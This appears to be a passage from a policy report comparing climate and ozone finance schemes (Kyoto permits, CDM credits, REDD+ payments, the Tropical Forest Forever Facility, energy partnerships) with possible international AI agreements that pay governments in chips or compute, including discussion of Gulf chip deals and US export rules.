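AI resembles the ozone case most closely in its supply chain. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and even fewer make advanced AI chips. Chips are also physical products that cross borders, so members of an agreement could refuse to sell them to outsiders, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. However, a developer outside the agreement might rent computing power abroad or copy a finished model over the internet, whereas refrigeration could not be supplied remotely.

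Frontier AI also has no cheap substitute. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which chemical kept it cold, so a country could give up CFCs and keep what it valued. A government that wants the most capable AI for its economy or its armed forces wants the same capability that makes the system dangerous. Safer methods of building such systems could help, but a government would have to believe that using them wouldn't put it behind its rivals.

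Violations of an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and drifts across borders, so scientists in South Korea could measure Chinese emissions without China's permission. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but not what developers are training inside it. Inspectors would need access to the buildings or the chips to find that out.

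Payments under an AI agreement would also work differently. The Multilateral Fund mostly paid for equipment and training for using substitutes, and a factory that had switched could do less harm than before. Payment in advanced chips would instead give inspectors more to monitor.

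## Whom did climate finance reach?

Climate programmes have often tied their payments to an emissions baseline, whereas the Montreal Protocol's fund mostly paid for equipment. They have paid countries with very different amounts to give up, from Russia, whose emissions had already fallen sharply, to South Africa, which gets most of its electricity from coal.

### Spare permits for Russia and Ukraine

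The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Each country got permits equal to its limit and could sell any it didn't need. Countries could also buy credits from individual projects in other industrialised countries (joint implementation) or in developing ones (the Clean Development Mechanism). *Carbon Trading* (Hepburn, 2007) reviews all three kinds of trade.

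Russia's and Ukraine's limits equalled their 1990 emissions. By the late 1990s, the collapse of Soviet industry had reduced Russia's emissions by more than a third and Ukraine's by around half. Both could meet their limits without further cuts and still have billions of tonnes of permits to sell, so their net cost of joining was close to zero. The spare permits, which critics called "hot air", were a side payment for joining.

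The United States was the obvious buyer, because its emissions were rising and its limit was 7% below the 1990 level. But the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of this kind before the negotiators finished, and President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. This was a clear case of adverse selection, because the country that needed to cut the most stayed out, while two countries stood to make money without cutting anything.

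The American exit made Russia's spare permits less valuable, but it also gave Russia a veto. The protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The American share was 36.1% and the Russian share 17.4%, so the other countries together had only 46.5%.

Russia used this position in 2001 to persuade the other countries to nearly double the credit it could claim for its forests, and then delayed ratification for three more years. In May 2004 the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Vladimir Putin indicated the same day that this would speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

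The WTO agreement had no clause about Kyoto, and Russia had other reasons to want good relations with Europe. Still, the timing and Putin's remark make it likely that the EU's support helped persuade Russia to join. If so, Russia could comply at no cost but still obtained a concession for joining, because the other countries needed it.

Russia's ratification brought the treaty into force but required no cuts in Russia. The spare permits could have raised global emissions, since buyers could emit more. Many European governments avoided them for this reason, and most of the permits went unsold, although Japan bought some from Ukraine.

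A country that was supposed to buy permits could also leave the Kyoto Protocol. Canada's emissions rose far above its limit, and in December 2011 its government announced it would withdraw. It said complying would have meant sending about C$14 billion to other countries.

### Credits for wind farms that needed no help

Developing countries had no emissions limits under Kyoto, so they could join at almost no cost. The Clean Development Mechanism also let them earn money. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2008) calls the mechanism the first global attempt to solve a problem of this kind through a market.

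Suppose a company plans a wind farm in India. It estimates that without the wind farm, power plants would emit 100,000 tonnes more carbon dioxide a year. This estimate is the baseline. The wind farm emits nothing, so the company earns 100,000 credits a year and sells them to a European power company, which can then emit 100,000 tonnes a year more than its limit.

If the credits made the wind farm possible, the two changes cancel out and the cut happens where it is cheaper. If the company would have built the wind farm anyway, global emissions rise by 100,000 tonnes a year. A wasted credit is worse than a wasted subsidy because it also permits extra pollution.

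Almost every developing country could join for free, so selection took place among projects, as it did among American power plants in the Acid Rain Program. China received more than half of the credits issued by 2012. The poorest African countries received very few, because they had little industry whose emissions a project could reduce.

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind farms under the Clean Development Mechanism went to projects that would very likely have been built without them. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the data covered 1,346 wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, 476 of them in the mechanism.

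The method compares these 476 wind farms with ones that developers built without credits. Suppose one developer built a wind farm without credits on a moderately windy site far from the grid, and another received credits for a similar wind farm with stronger winds and a shorter grid connection. The second project should have been profitable without the credits. By this comparison, about 54% of the subsidised wind farms looked strictly more profitable than an unsubsidised competitor.

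The estimate is cautious because it doesn't count a subsidised wind farm as wasted if it had better wind but a worse grid connection than its unsubsidised competitor, since the two can't be ranked. But some unsubsidised wind farms may have had advantages that are missing from the data, such as cheap land or a well-connected owner, which would make the subsidised ones look less in need of subsidy than they were. Such advantages seem unlikely to account for half the credits.

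When the research first appeared as a working paper, the London School of Economics calculated that the same rate of waste across the whole mechanism could have added 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. This claim is much weaker, because other projects may have been better or worse than Indian wind farms, and because the figure implies nearly 12 billion credits when the mechanism had issued only around 2 billion by then.

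### Making a gas in order to destroy it

The most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. According to a Macmillan environmental science textbook, Kyoto's rules counted HFC-23 as 11,700 times as harmful as carbon dioxide, so a factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed.

Suppose a factory produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23 as a by-product of each tonne of refrigerant. Destroying that gas earns 351 credits, worth €3,510 at €10 each. The factory could easily earn more from the credits than from selling the refrigerant.

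Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) reports that the equipment to destroy HFC-23 cost only a couple of million dollars per factory. Wara told the programme that rich countries had spent billions on these credits, and that one industry was absorbing the money meant for reducing emissions across the developing world. At the time, HFC-23 projects supplied almost 30% of the credits on the market.

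To prevent some abuse, the mechanism admitted only factories that had already been making these gases between 2000 and 2004, and it capped how much each could earn. But CDM Watch, a group that monitored the market, found factories that produced less HFC-23 while they couldn't earn credits and more once they could. The extra gas raised the baseline, which was calculated as if a factory without credits would have released all the HFC-23 it produced.

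These factories posed a different problem from the wind farms. Most of them probably would have released the gas without payment, so much of the destruction was a real gain. The buyers' mistake was to pay the same price per tonne for very cheap cuts as for expensive ones, which gave the factories enormous rents and a reason to produce more. If buyers had paid only for the equipment, as the Multilateral Fund usually did, they could have had the same benefit for a tiny fraction of the money.

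The credits also worked against the Montreal Protocol, since they made it more profitable to produce HCFC-22, which damages the ozone layer. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. By then the price of all the mechanism's credits had fallen from around €20 in 2008 to less than €1, so developers who had needed the income now received little of it.

VoxDev warns that the Paris Agreement's carbon markets and new schemes in China and India let credits be traded under similar rules.

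### Norway's offer to Guyana

Payments for forests raise the baseline problem for whole countries. Under REDD+, a programme that grew out of the UN climate talks, rich countries pay developing ones to reduce emissions from forest loss. In 2009 Norway offered Guyana up to $250 million over five years. Forest covers about 85% of Guyana, and the country was clearing very little of it.

*Guyana* (2016), from Norway's Ministry of the Environment, sets out the terms under which Norway would pay Guyana a year in arrears. Guyana would get the full amount if it cleared no more than 0.056% of its forest in a year, its 2010 rate. It would get less if it cleared more, and nothing at 0.1%.

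Norway had reason to pay Guyana despite the country's low deforestation rate. Countries with little deforestation hold about a fifth of the remaining tropical forest, and they can't earn much by reducing a rate that is already low. If only countries with high deforestation received payments, loggers and miners might move to places like Guyana. The case for paying a possible AI haven before developers arrive is similar.

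It is difficult to estimate how much forest Guyana would have lost without payments. *The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* (2022) puts Guyana's historical deforestation rate at 0.02% a year and the agreed reference level at 0.275%, nearly fourteen times as high. Guyana was almost certain to stay below that level. In *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines*, Dezécache, Salles and Hérault (2018) warn that countries with a lot of forest and little deforestation can predict very high losses and collect large payments for doing nothing.

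### Did the payments protect Guyana's forest?

The payments to Guyana may still have reduced deforestation. Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019) estimate in *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss* that the country lost 35% less tree cover from 2010 to 2015 than it would have without the payments, which avoided 12.8 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions.

Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019) describes how researchers compared Guyana with a "synthetic Guyana". They built it from forest data for similar countries, such as Suriname and Gabon, and figures on mining profits, farming and population. Small gold mines cause most of Guyana's deforestation, and gold prices had risen sharply. Tree loss rose by 30% in the synthetic country but stayed roughly level in the real one.

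Even if this estimate is right, the official reference level greatly exaggerated the gain. If Guyana cleared 0.056% of its forest in a year, the reference level implied that it had saved another 0.219%. A 35% reduction would mean it had saved about 0.03%, roughly a seventh as much. Norway paid $250 million for 12.8 million tons, or about $20 a ton.

Timothy Laing, an economist who has studied the programme, told Mongabay that it wasn't clear why the payments would have reduced deforestation, since Guyana spent little of the money during those years.

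By 2016, about $80 million of the $150 million that Norway had paid had been set aside for a hydroelectric project, which never went ahead as planned. The prospect of payment could still have influenced the government, and Norway had also helped it build a good forest monitoring system.

Estimates of Guyana's tree loss after 2015 conflict. Roopsind and colleagues found that it more than doubled once the payments ended, and concluded that protection may not last without continued payments. Guyana's forestry commission used sharper satellite images and found no such rise. It attributed much of the apparent loss in 2016 and 2017 to trees that died during a strong El Niño. Both datasets show low losses in 2018. The reported rise is therefore weak evidence that the payments had been holding deforestation down.

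Norway did not enforce its terms strictly. Its environment ministry reported that Guyana's deforestation rate was 0.065% in 2014, above the limit for full payment, and Guyana exceeded that limit in several years. Norway still paid out the remaining balance in 2019. REDD-Monitor's *Crooked Carbon Business*, a critical blog post, reports that the oil company Hess agreed in 2022 to pay $750 million for 37.5 million of Guyana's carbon credits, or $20 each.

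### Brazil and Indonesia had more to give up

Norway also promised up to $1 billion each to Brazil and Indonesia, which were losing far more forest. These offers reached the countries that mattered for reducing deforestation, but it is harder to show that they reduced it much.

In Brazil, deforestation has followed elections more closely than payments. It rose under President Jair Bolsonaro. His government dissolved the committees that ran the Amazon Fund, and Norway stopped paying in 2019. Norway resumed paying when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to office in 2023. *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation* (Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, 2026) announced another payment in November 2026, after Amazon deforestation had fallen by 70% in four years to a record low.

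Norway paid Brazil by results, so it didn't reward years of high deforestation. But the offer didn't prevent it under Bolsonaro, because his government was willing to lose the money. Lula's government wanted to protect the forest anyway, so the payments probably did more to help it carry out its policy than to change its mind.

In Indonesia, the main policy was a moratorium from 2011 on new licences to log forest or convert it to plantations. *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* (Groom, Palmer and Sileci, 2022) compared forest inside the moratorium with similar forest outside it. By 2018 the moratorium had saved between 117,000 and 150,000 hectares of dryland forest, at most 0.22% of the land it covered. Groom, Palmer and Sileci found no effect on peatland.

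Selection within the country helps explain this. Companies that already held licences could keep clearing, and much of the protected land was probably not very profitable to clear. District governments could also reclassify forest and license it to companies.

Norway agreed to pay $56.2 million, at $5 a tonne, for 11.2 million tonnes of emissions avoided in 2017. The baseline was average deforestation from 2006 to 2016, which is a poor guide to any single year because fires, weather and palm oil prices vary so much. Perhaps by luck, the result was close to the 8 to 13 million tonnes a year that Groom and colleagues estimate for 2011 to 2017. Norway had agreed to pay for only one of those seven years, so its payment works out at less than $1 a tonne over the whole period.

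Indonesia was less satisfied. It ended the partnership in 2021, when the money still hadn't arrived, and was paid only after the two governments signed a new agreement in 2022.

### A fund that pays for standing forest

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF), which Brazil launched in November 2025, avoids national baselines by paying for every hectare of forest still standing. Dialogue Earth's *What is the Tropical Forest Forever fund and will it work* gives the planned rate as $4 per hectare a year, minus $400 to $800 for each hectare a country clears. Countries must keep deforestation below 0.5% a year, and at least 20% of the money must go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

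A country with 10 million hectares of forest would start with $40 million. It would lose $2 million of this if it cleared 5,000 hectares and $8 million if it cleared 20,000. The deductions give every member a reason to clear less, but most of the money pays for forest that may never have been in danger, as in van Benthem and Kerr's model of paying everyone.

The deductions may also be too small where the pressure to clear forest is greatest. The Rainforest Foundation Norway (Regnskogfondet, 2025) calculates that they would cost a government $450 to $850 per cleared hectare. This is more than some of the least profitable land uses, such as small-scale cattle farming, bring in, but it would do less to deter a government that expects large revenues from mines or plantations.

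Brazil would receive 31% of the payments from the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF), according to Plans for the Planet's *Three days to TFFF launch*. Indonesia could get up to $447 million a year, but only if its deforestation starts to fall, while a country like Guyana could qualify by carrying on as before.

Governments and charities would lend the fund $25 billion, and private investors would add $100 billion. The fund would invest it all in bonds that pay more than it owes its lenders, and forest countries would get the difference. The organisers are now seeking $50 billion for a first stage.

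By 12 November 2026, the EU and 66 countries had endorsed the fund. Its backers had promised $7.8 billion, $2.2 billion short of the target for the end of the year, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026). Koop (2026), in *Fondo para proteger los bosques tropicales cumple un año*, counted only eight countries that had promised money. Endorsing the fund costs nothing, so an endorsement is weak evidence that a country will pay or protect more forest.

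Some of the promises depend on each other. Norway's loan of up to $3 billion requires the fund to reach $10 billion by the end of 2026, and Indonesia will invest $1 billion once Brazil has contributed. Norway's prime minister has also offered up to 20% of the total, which would be only $2 billion if the fund just reached its target. These conditions protect each lender from having to pay alone, but one missing contribution could delay several others. Canada promised up to C$560 million a few days later, which still left a large gap.

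The fund's interim board adopted a charter in July 2026, and TFFF (2026) lists seven members: Brazil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Indonesia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. As the board grows, it will seek to keep equal numbers of forest countries and sponsors. But negotiators are still settling some of the rules, including how to penalise damage to forests. Forest countries can't expect payments before 2028.

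### Paying countries to use less coal

The Just Energy Transition Partnerships offered much larger sums to a few countries that depend on fossil fuels. Groups of rich countries promised loans, grants and investment, and each recipient agreed to a plan for cleaner electricity.

| Country | Year agreed | Initial promise | Was the United States a payer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2021 | $8.5 billion | Yes, until 2025 |
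| Indonesia | 2022 | $20 billion | Yes, until 2025 |
| Vietnam | 2022 | $15.5 billion | Yes, until 2025 |
| Senegal | 2023 | €2.5 billion | No |

The offer attracted some countries with much to change, since South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam all burn a lot of coal. Senegal had less to change because it has hardly any coal power. The most important country that did not join was India, which uses about twice as much coal as the four members combined. Rich countries discussed a partnership with India in 2022 and 2023, but Indian officials objected to singling out coal, which supplies about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

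The finance was also less generous than it looks from the totals. Only about 4% of South Africa's original $8.5 billion was grants. Most of the rest was loans, and the side payment in a loan is only the interest it saves. A government that borrows $1 billion at 3% instead of 8% saves $50 million a year, which may not be much compared with the cost of closing power stations and finding other work for miners.

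The money arrived slowly. France and Germany each agreed to lend South Africa €300 million in 2022, but by early 2025 payers had approved only about $1 billion of Indonesia's $20 billion, and Vietnam's partnership had funded few projects. The partnerships also had a limited effect on coal. South Africa closed one old power station in 2022 but postponed closing several others because it was short of electricity. Indonesia's investment plan left out the fast-growing group of coal plants that companies run for their own factories.

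In March 2025 the United States withdrew from all three of the partnerships it had joined. The total promised to South Africa, which other countries had helped raise to $13.8 billion, fell to $12.8 billion. The other payers stayed, and Germany replaced the United States as joint leader in Indonesia. South Africa's direct loss was modest, but the withdrawal showed that a new government could cancel an offer while the recipient was still carrying out a decades-long plan.

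### Three ways to fail

These programmes failed in three main ways, and several of them had more than one problem.

| Programme | Adverse selection | Bad baseline | Payer who did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto permits | Russia and Ukraine had nothing to cut | Emissions before the Soviet collapse | Canada withdrew |
| Clean Development Mechanism | Wind farms that needed no help | HFC-23 that factories made to earn credits | Credit prices collapsed |
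| Norway and Guyana | Guyana was clearing little forest | Almost fourteen times the historical rate | No, Norway paid in full |
| Norway and Indonesia | Much of the protected land was unattractive to clear | An average of very different years | Norway paid years late |
| Tropical Forest Forever Facility | Likely, since low-deforestation countries qualify easily | It uses no national forecast | Still short of its target |
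| Energy partnerships | India stayed out | Not the main problem | The United States withdrew |

Adverse selection and bad baselines are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Russia had nothing to cut because its baseline was out of date. But Guyana would have had little deforestation to prevent even with a perfect forecast. Indonesia was an important country to include, though its payment was based on a poor baseline. Better measurement would help correct bad baselines but do little about adverse selection.

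Unreliable payers can worsen selection, just as lower payments do. If the governments in the six-jurisdiction example expected to receive the $4 billion only half the time, and had to bear the costs either way, D would drop out and the payments would remove 5% of the risk instead of 14%.

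## Whom do offers of AI chips and computing attract?

The climate programmes mostly paid in money, which any government can use. Chips and computing time are worth much more to some governments than to others. A government that wants its own AI industry may accept inspections to get them, while one with no data centres has little reason to. Payment in compute might attract the jurisdictions whose conduct matters and leave out many that would have taken cash without promising anything. But it also gives members more of the equipment the agreement is supposed to control.

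### How payment in kind sorts recipients

Economists have usually preferred cash to payment in kind, because people can spend cash on whatever they value most. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argue for an exception when a government can't observe who needs help. It can then offer what they call an "indicator good", something that the people it wants to help value more than others do.

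In one of their examples, people who report an income of $1,000 receive $5,000 in cash. Honest recipients spend $2,000 on cheap housing. Impostors have another $9,000 of hidden income and live somewhere better. If the government replaces $2,000 of the cash with cheap housing, honest recipients lose nothing, since they would have spent the money on it anyway. Impostors value the cheap housing at less than $2,000, so they gain less by pretending to be poor.

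The best policy usually goes a little further than honest recipients would like, for example by offering even cheaper housing and more cash. This leaves honest recipients only slightly worse off but deters impostors, so the government can afford to be more generous.

Chips could be an indicator good that signals AI ambition. The table below lists the six invented jurisdictions again and adds a value for a package of chips that costs the payer $6 billion a year. Export controls are assumed to prevent governments from getting the chips any other way.

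| Jurisdiction | Net cost of joining ($bn) | Share of the risk | Value of the chips ($bn) | Accepts $6bn in cash? | Accepts the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1% | 0 | Yes | Joins without them |
| B | 1 | 2% | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| C | 2 | 3% | 1 | Yes | No |
| D | 4 | 9% | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 15 | 25% | 16 | No | Yes |
| F | 60 | 60% | 10 | No | No |

The chip offer removes 34% of the risk for $12 billion, while the cash offer removes 14% for $24 billion. The chip offer does better because it attracts E and wastes no money on A, B and C. Neither offer attracts F, which already has plenty of chips.

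E values the chips at more than they cost the payer only because it can't buy them. Suppose a rival supplier sells the same chips for $6 billion without inspections. E could then gain $10 billion by buying them but only $1 billion by joining, so it would stay out. The payments would attract only D and remove 9% of the risk. A government that learned to make its own chips would have a similar choice.

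Nichols and Zeckhauser's scheme also depends on preventing resale. If members could sell the chips for $6 billion, B and C would join for the money, and E could buy chips from them without letting in any inspectors.

### Which governments can chips screen out?

In the housing example, impostors want the cheap housing less than honest recipients do. But a government that wants chips for a secret military project may want them more than anyone, and might accept inspections of its declared data centres to get them. Offering chips can screen out governments that have no interest in AI, but not ones that intend to cheat.

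Nichols and Zeckhauser also discuss "ordeals", which are burdens that people must bear to qualify for help. If one person would gain 100 units from a programme and another would gain 10, a burden of 11 units on each keeps out only the second. Strict security standards for data centres might sort governments in this way, and would be more useful than most ordeals. But, like other ordeals, they would not keep out the most determined cheat.

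Chips may also fail to attract some possible AI havens. A poor country can't do much with them until it has reliable electricity and somewhere to put them, so its government might prefer cash.

Then there is the effect on the risk itself. Suppose the chips multiply a member's risk by *m*, and the rules remove a share *e* of whatever risk there is. The deal makes the world safer only if

*m*(1 − *e*) < 1

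If the chips double a member's risk, the rules have to remove half of the doubled risk to bring it back to its original level. The 34% above assumes the rules remove all of it. If they remove 80%, the chip offer reduces the original risk by about 20%, while the cash offer reduces it by 11%. If they remove less than about 63%, the cash offer reduces the risk more, although it costs twice as much.

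The case for offering compute depends heavily on how well inspections work. If inspections are weak, attracting ambitious governments could be worse than attracting none.

### Microsoft's deal with G42

No government has yet run a large programme that offers chips in return for safety rules, but existing deals show who wants chips and what they will give up for them.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president joined its board. Under American pressure, G42 had already begun to sell its Chinese investments and remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

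In return, G42 got capital and easier access to American technology. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up computing power in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a 2020 model, and that it had since received licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft kept control of these chips, so the UAE gained computing power on its territory without owning all of it.

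G42 had real links with China that American officials cared about, so the offer went to a company with something to give up, as the theory of payment in kind would predict. It is less clear how much of the change came from Microsoft's offer and how much from the fear of losing American chips altogether.

The deal also had a small connection with AI safety. After consulting both governments, the two companies signed an assurance agreement covering security, trade rules and responsible AI. In May 2024, G42 and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which ask developers to assess severe risks from their models. But those commitments were voluntary and weren't a condition of Microsoft's investment.

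### Half a million chips a year

The two governments announced a much larger plan when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. It included an AI campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and the rest for American companies working there. The UAE promised to protect the technology from diversion and to fund data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in the UAE.

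Nvidia also agreed that month to supply Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Humain's chief executive later said the company would not buy from Huawei.

The US granted the permissions slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. For G42, that was about a third of its reported share for a single year.

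Buyers in both countries paid for the chips, and both governments also promised large investments in the United States. The side payment was permission to buy, which is worth the value of the chips to the buyer minus their price. This permission costs the country granting it very little and even brings its companies revenue, but it attracts only governments that can afford the chips. The Gulf states had money, cheap energy and ambitious plans for AI, so they were close to ideal customers.

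In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE better terms. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets UAE government agencies and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42 and a related firm, Core42. Freifeld (2026) reports that American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, also qualify.

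G42 and Core42 have to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that the approval expires automatically on that date unless the department acts. The approval for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies. Even this favoured partner's access therefore depends on a list of named buyers and on two of its leading AI companies coming under American control.

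Saudi Arabia was in the same restricted export group as the UAE when the 2025 deals were announced, but the July rule moved only the UAE.

The stated reasons for the rule are the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its investments there, its export controls and its help in the war with Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the chips as a reward for military support. None of these reasons concerns how developers in the UAE test their models or what they may train.

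The Gulf deals therefore support only part of the argument for payment in kind. Offers of chips attracted jurisdictions with serious AI ambitions, which made costly changes to get them. But the payer chose among these jurisdictions for their money and loyalty, and there is no evidence that they would have accepted limits on frontier development for the same chips.

### The rule with three tiers

Before the Gulf deals, the United States had tried to set terms for every country. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Most other countries were in the middle tier.

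A middle-tier country could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. It could double that number by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. A company that met American security standards could also apply to import up to 320,000 chips over two years.

The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule offered large clusters of chips and the most advanced American models to destinations that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), approved data centres would have had to meet basic security obligations from January 2026. The rule also controlled exports of closed model weights, the unpublished numbers that make up a trained model.

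Within the middle tier, the rule offered a rough menu of contracts. A country with few plans for AI would never have reached the first limit, so it had no reason to accept any conditions. Accepting them would have revealed that a country wanted more chips. The rule would therefore have sorted countries by ambition, much as the housing example sorts people by need.

The division between the tiers worked less well for this purpose because it depended on a country's relations with the United States. An ally with no AI rules could buy chips freely. The security conditions would have improved safety by making dangerous models harder to steal, but they didn't require anyone to test models before release or to stop a risky training run.

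Nobody found out which governments would have signed, because the department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. The UAE got a much better deal two days after that announcement. A government that had quickly accepted the security conditions would have made concessions for chips that it could soon seek without them. The next time the United States makes a general offer, some governments may remember that it was better to wait.

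On the day it abandoned the rule, the department also warned companies that using certain Huawei AI chips could break American export law. The warning made Chinese chips a worse alternative to American ones for governments considering them. Threats like this can preserve the value of American chips for a while, but they also give other countries a reason to stop depending on American chips.

### The American AI Exports Program

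President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of American companies to put together packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular countries. Federal agencies can support the sales with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

The order's main purpose is to spread American technology and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's rivals. The companies must follow export controls and include measures to protect the models and systems from cyberattacks. Buyers don't have to adopt any rules on testing or training frontier models.

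Because financing is available, the programme could reach countries that couldn't afford a deal like the UAE's. But a finished package is more useful to a government that wants hospitals or tax offices to use AI than to one that wants to train its own frontier models, so the programme would probably attract governments of the first kind more than the second. If a later agreement offered the same packages in exchange for adopting safety rules, many of the recipients might have little AI development to regulate.

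### Renting out the chips

A jurisdiction can pass on the benefit of its chips without selling them. If a data centre in Malaysia rents computing to a Chinese company, the chips stay where inspectors expect to find them. Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition against resale would need to cover the use of the chips as well as the chips themselves.

For years American law let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that cloud computing wasn't subject to them. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

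Quartz (2026) reports concerns that subsidiaries of Chinese companies in countries such as Malaysia had acquired advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences after the United States stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that companies with Chinese parents still needed licences wherever they were located, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule.

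Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power used in export law. That is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a modern frontier training run needs.

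Data centres that already supply this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies can be exempt. It also finally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

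The new condition raises the net cost of accepting American chips by the income a host country loses from Chinese customers. Countries whose data centres rely most on those customers have the strongest reason to refuse the chips or look for another supplier. They may also be the countries whose cooperation the United States most needs, so this selection could work against the United States.

The rule has little to do with how safely anyone develops AI. A careful Chinese developer needs the same licence as a careless one, while an American company can rent the same chips for a dangerous experiment. But the rule does require data centres to know who their large customers are. A safety agreement would also require that information, and some idea of what those customers are training.

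### What a payer can switch off

Compute has an important advantage over a cash grant for enforcement. The payer can stop supplying it to a member that breaks the rules, and a member whose AI services run on the payer's machines can't rely on savings for long.

Suppose jurisdiction D receives computing worth $6 billion a year and spends $4 billion a year on compliance. If it cheats, it saves $4 billion in the first year. If inspectors then catch it and the payer cuts it off, it loses its net gain from membership of $2 billion a year. Three years after the cutoff, it is worse off than if it had complied.

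The threat is weaker if D received three years' worth of chips at the start, since the payer could only refuse to replace them. Cloud computing and access to models are much easier to withdraw than hardware in the member's own buildings.

But a payer that can cut off a member for cheating can also cut off one that has done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two new models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to restrict access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, and suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

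The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports that, according to Anthropic, the suspension happened because Commerce Department officials feared that someone could compromise the models and misuse them. That fear had nothing to do with foreign governments' conduct, so governments that relied on the models couldn't have avoided the suspension by behaving better, and it did nothing to encourage compliance.

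Many of them were alarmed. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, calls the shutdown the first time Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* argues that European governments and companies should prioritize controlling their dependence on foreign technology. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* describes similar reactions in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026), in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, report that the debate over sovereign AI also revived in India.

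### Who is most afraid of depending on the payer?

Fear of a sudden cut-off doesn't affect all jurisdictions equally. Suppose D and E would each lose $8 billion in unusable buildings, software and contracts if the payer withdrew the chips without cause, and would still bear the cost of compliance. If *q* is the chance of this happening in a given year, a jurisdiction that values the chips at *c* and has a net cost of *n* joins if

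(1 − *q*)*c* − 8*q* ≥ *n*

D joins as long as *q* is below about 14%. E joins only if *q* is below about 4%, because it would gain just $1 billion from the deal even with no risk of withdrawal. With a 10% chance of withdrawal, E drops out and the payments remove 9% of the risk instead of 34%. A has nothing that depends on the chips, so the chance of withdrawal doesn't deter it.

An unreliable payer could therefore lose the main advantage of paying in compute. Jurisdictions with ambitious plans would build the most around the payer's technology, but they also have the most reason to develop an alternative.

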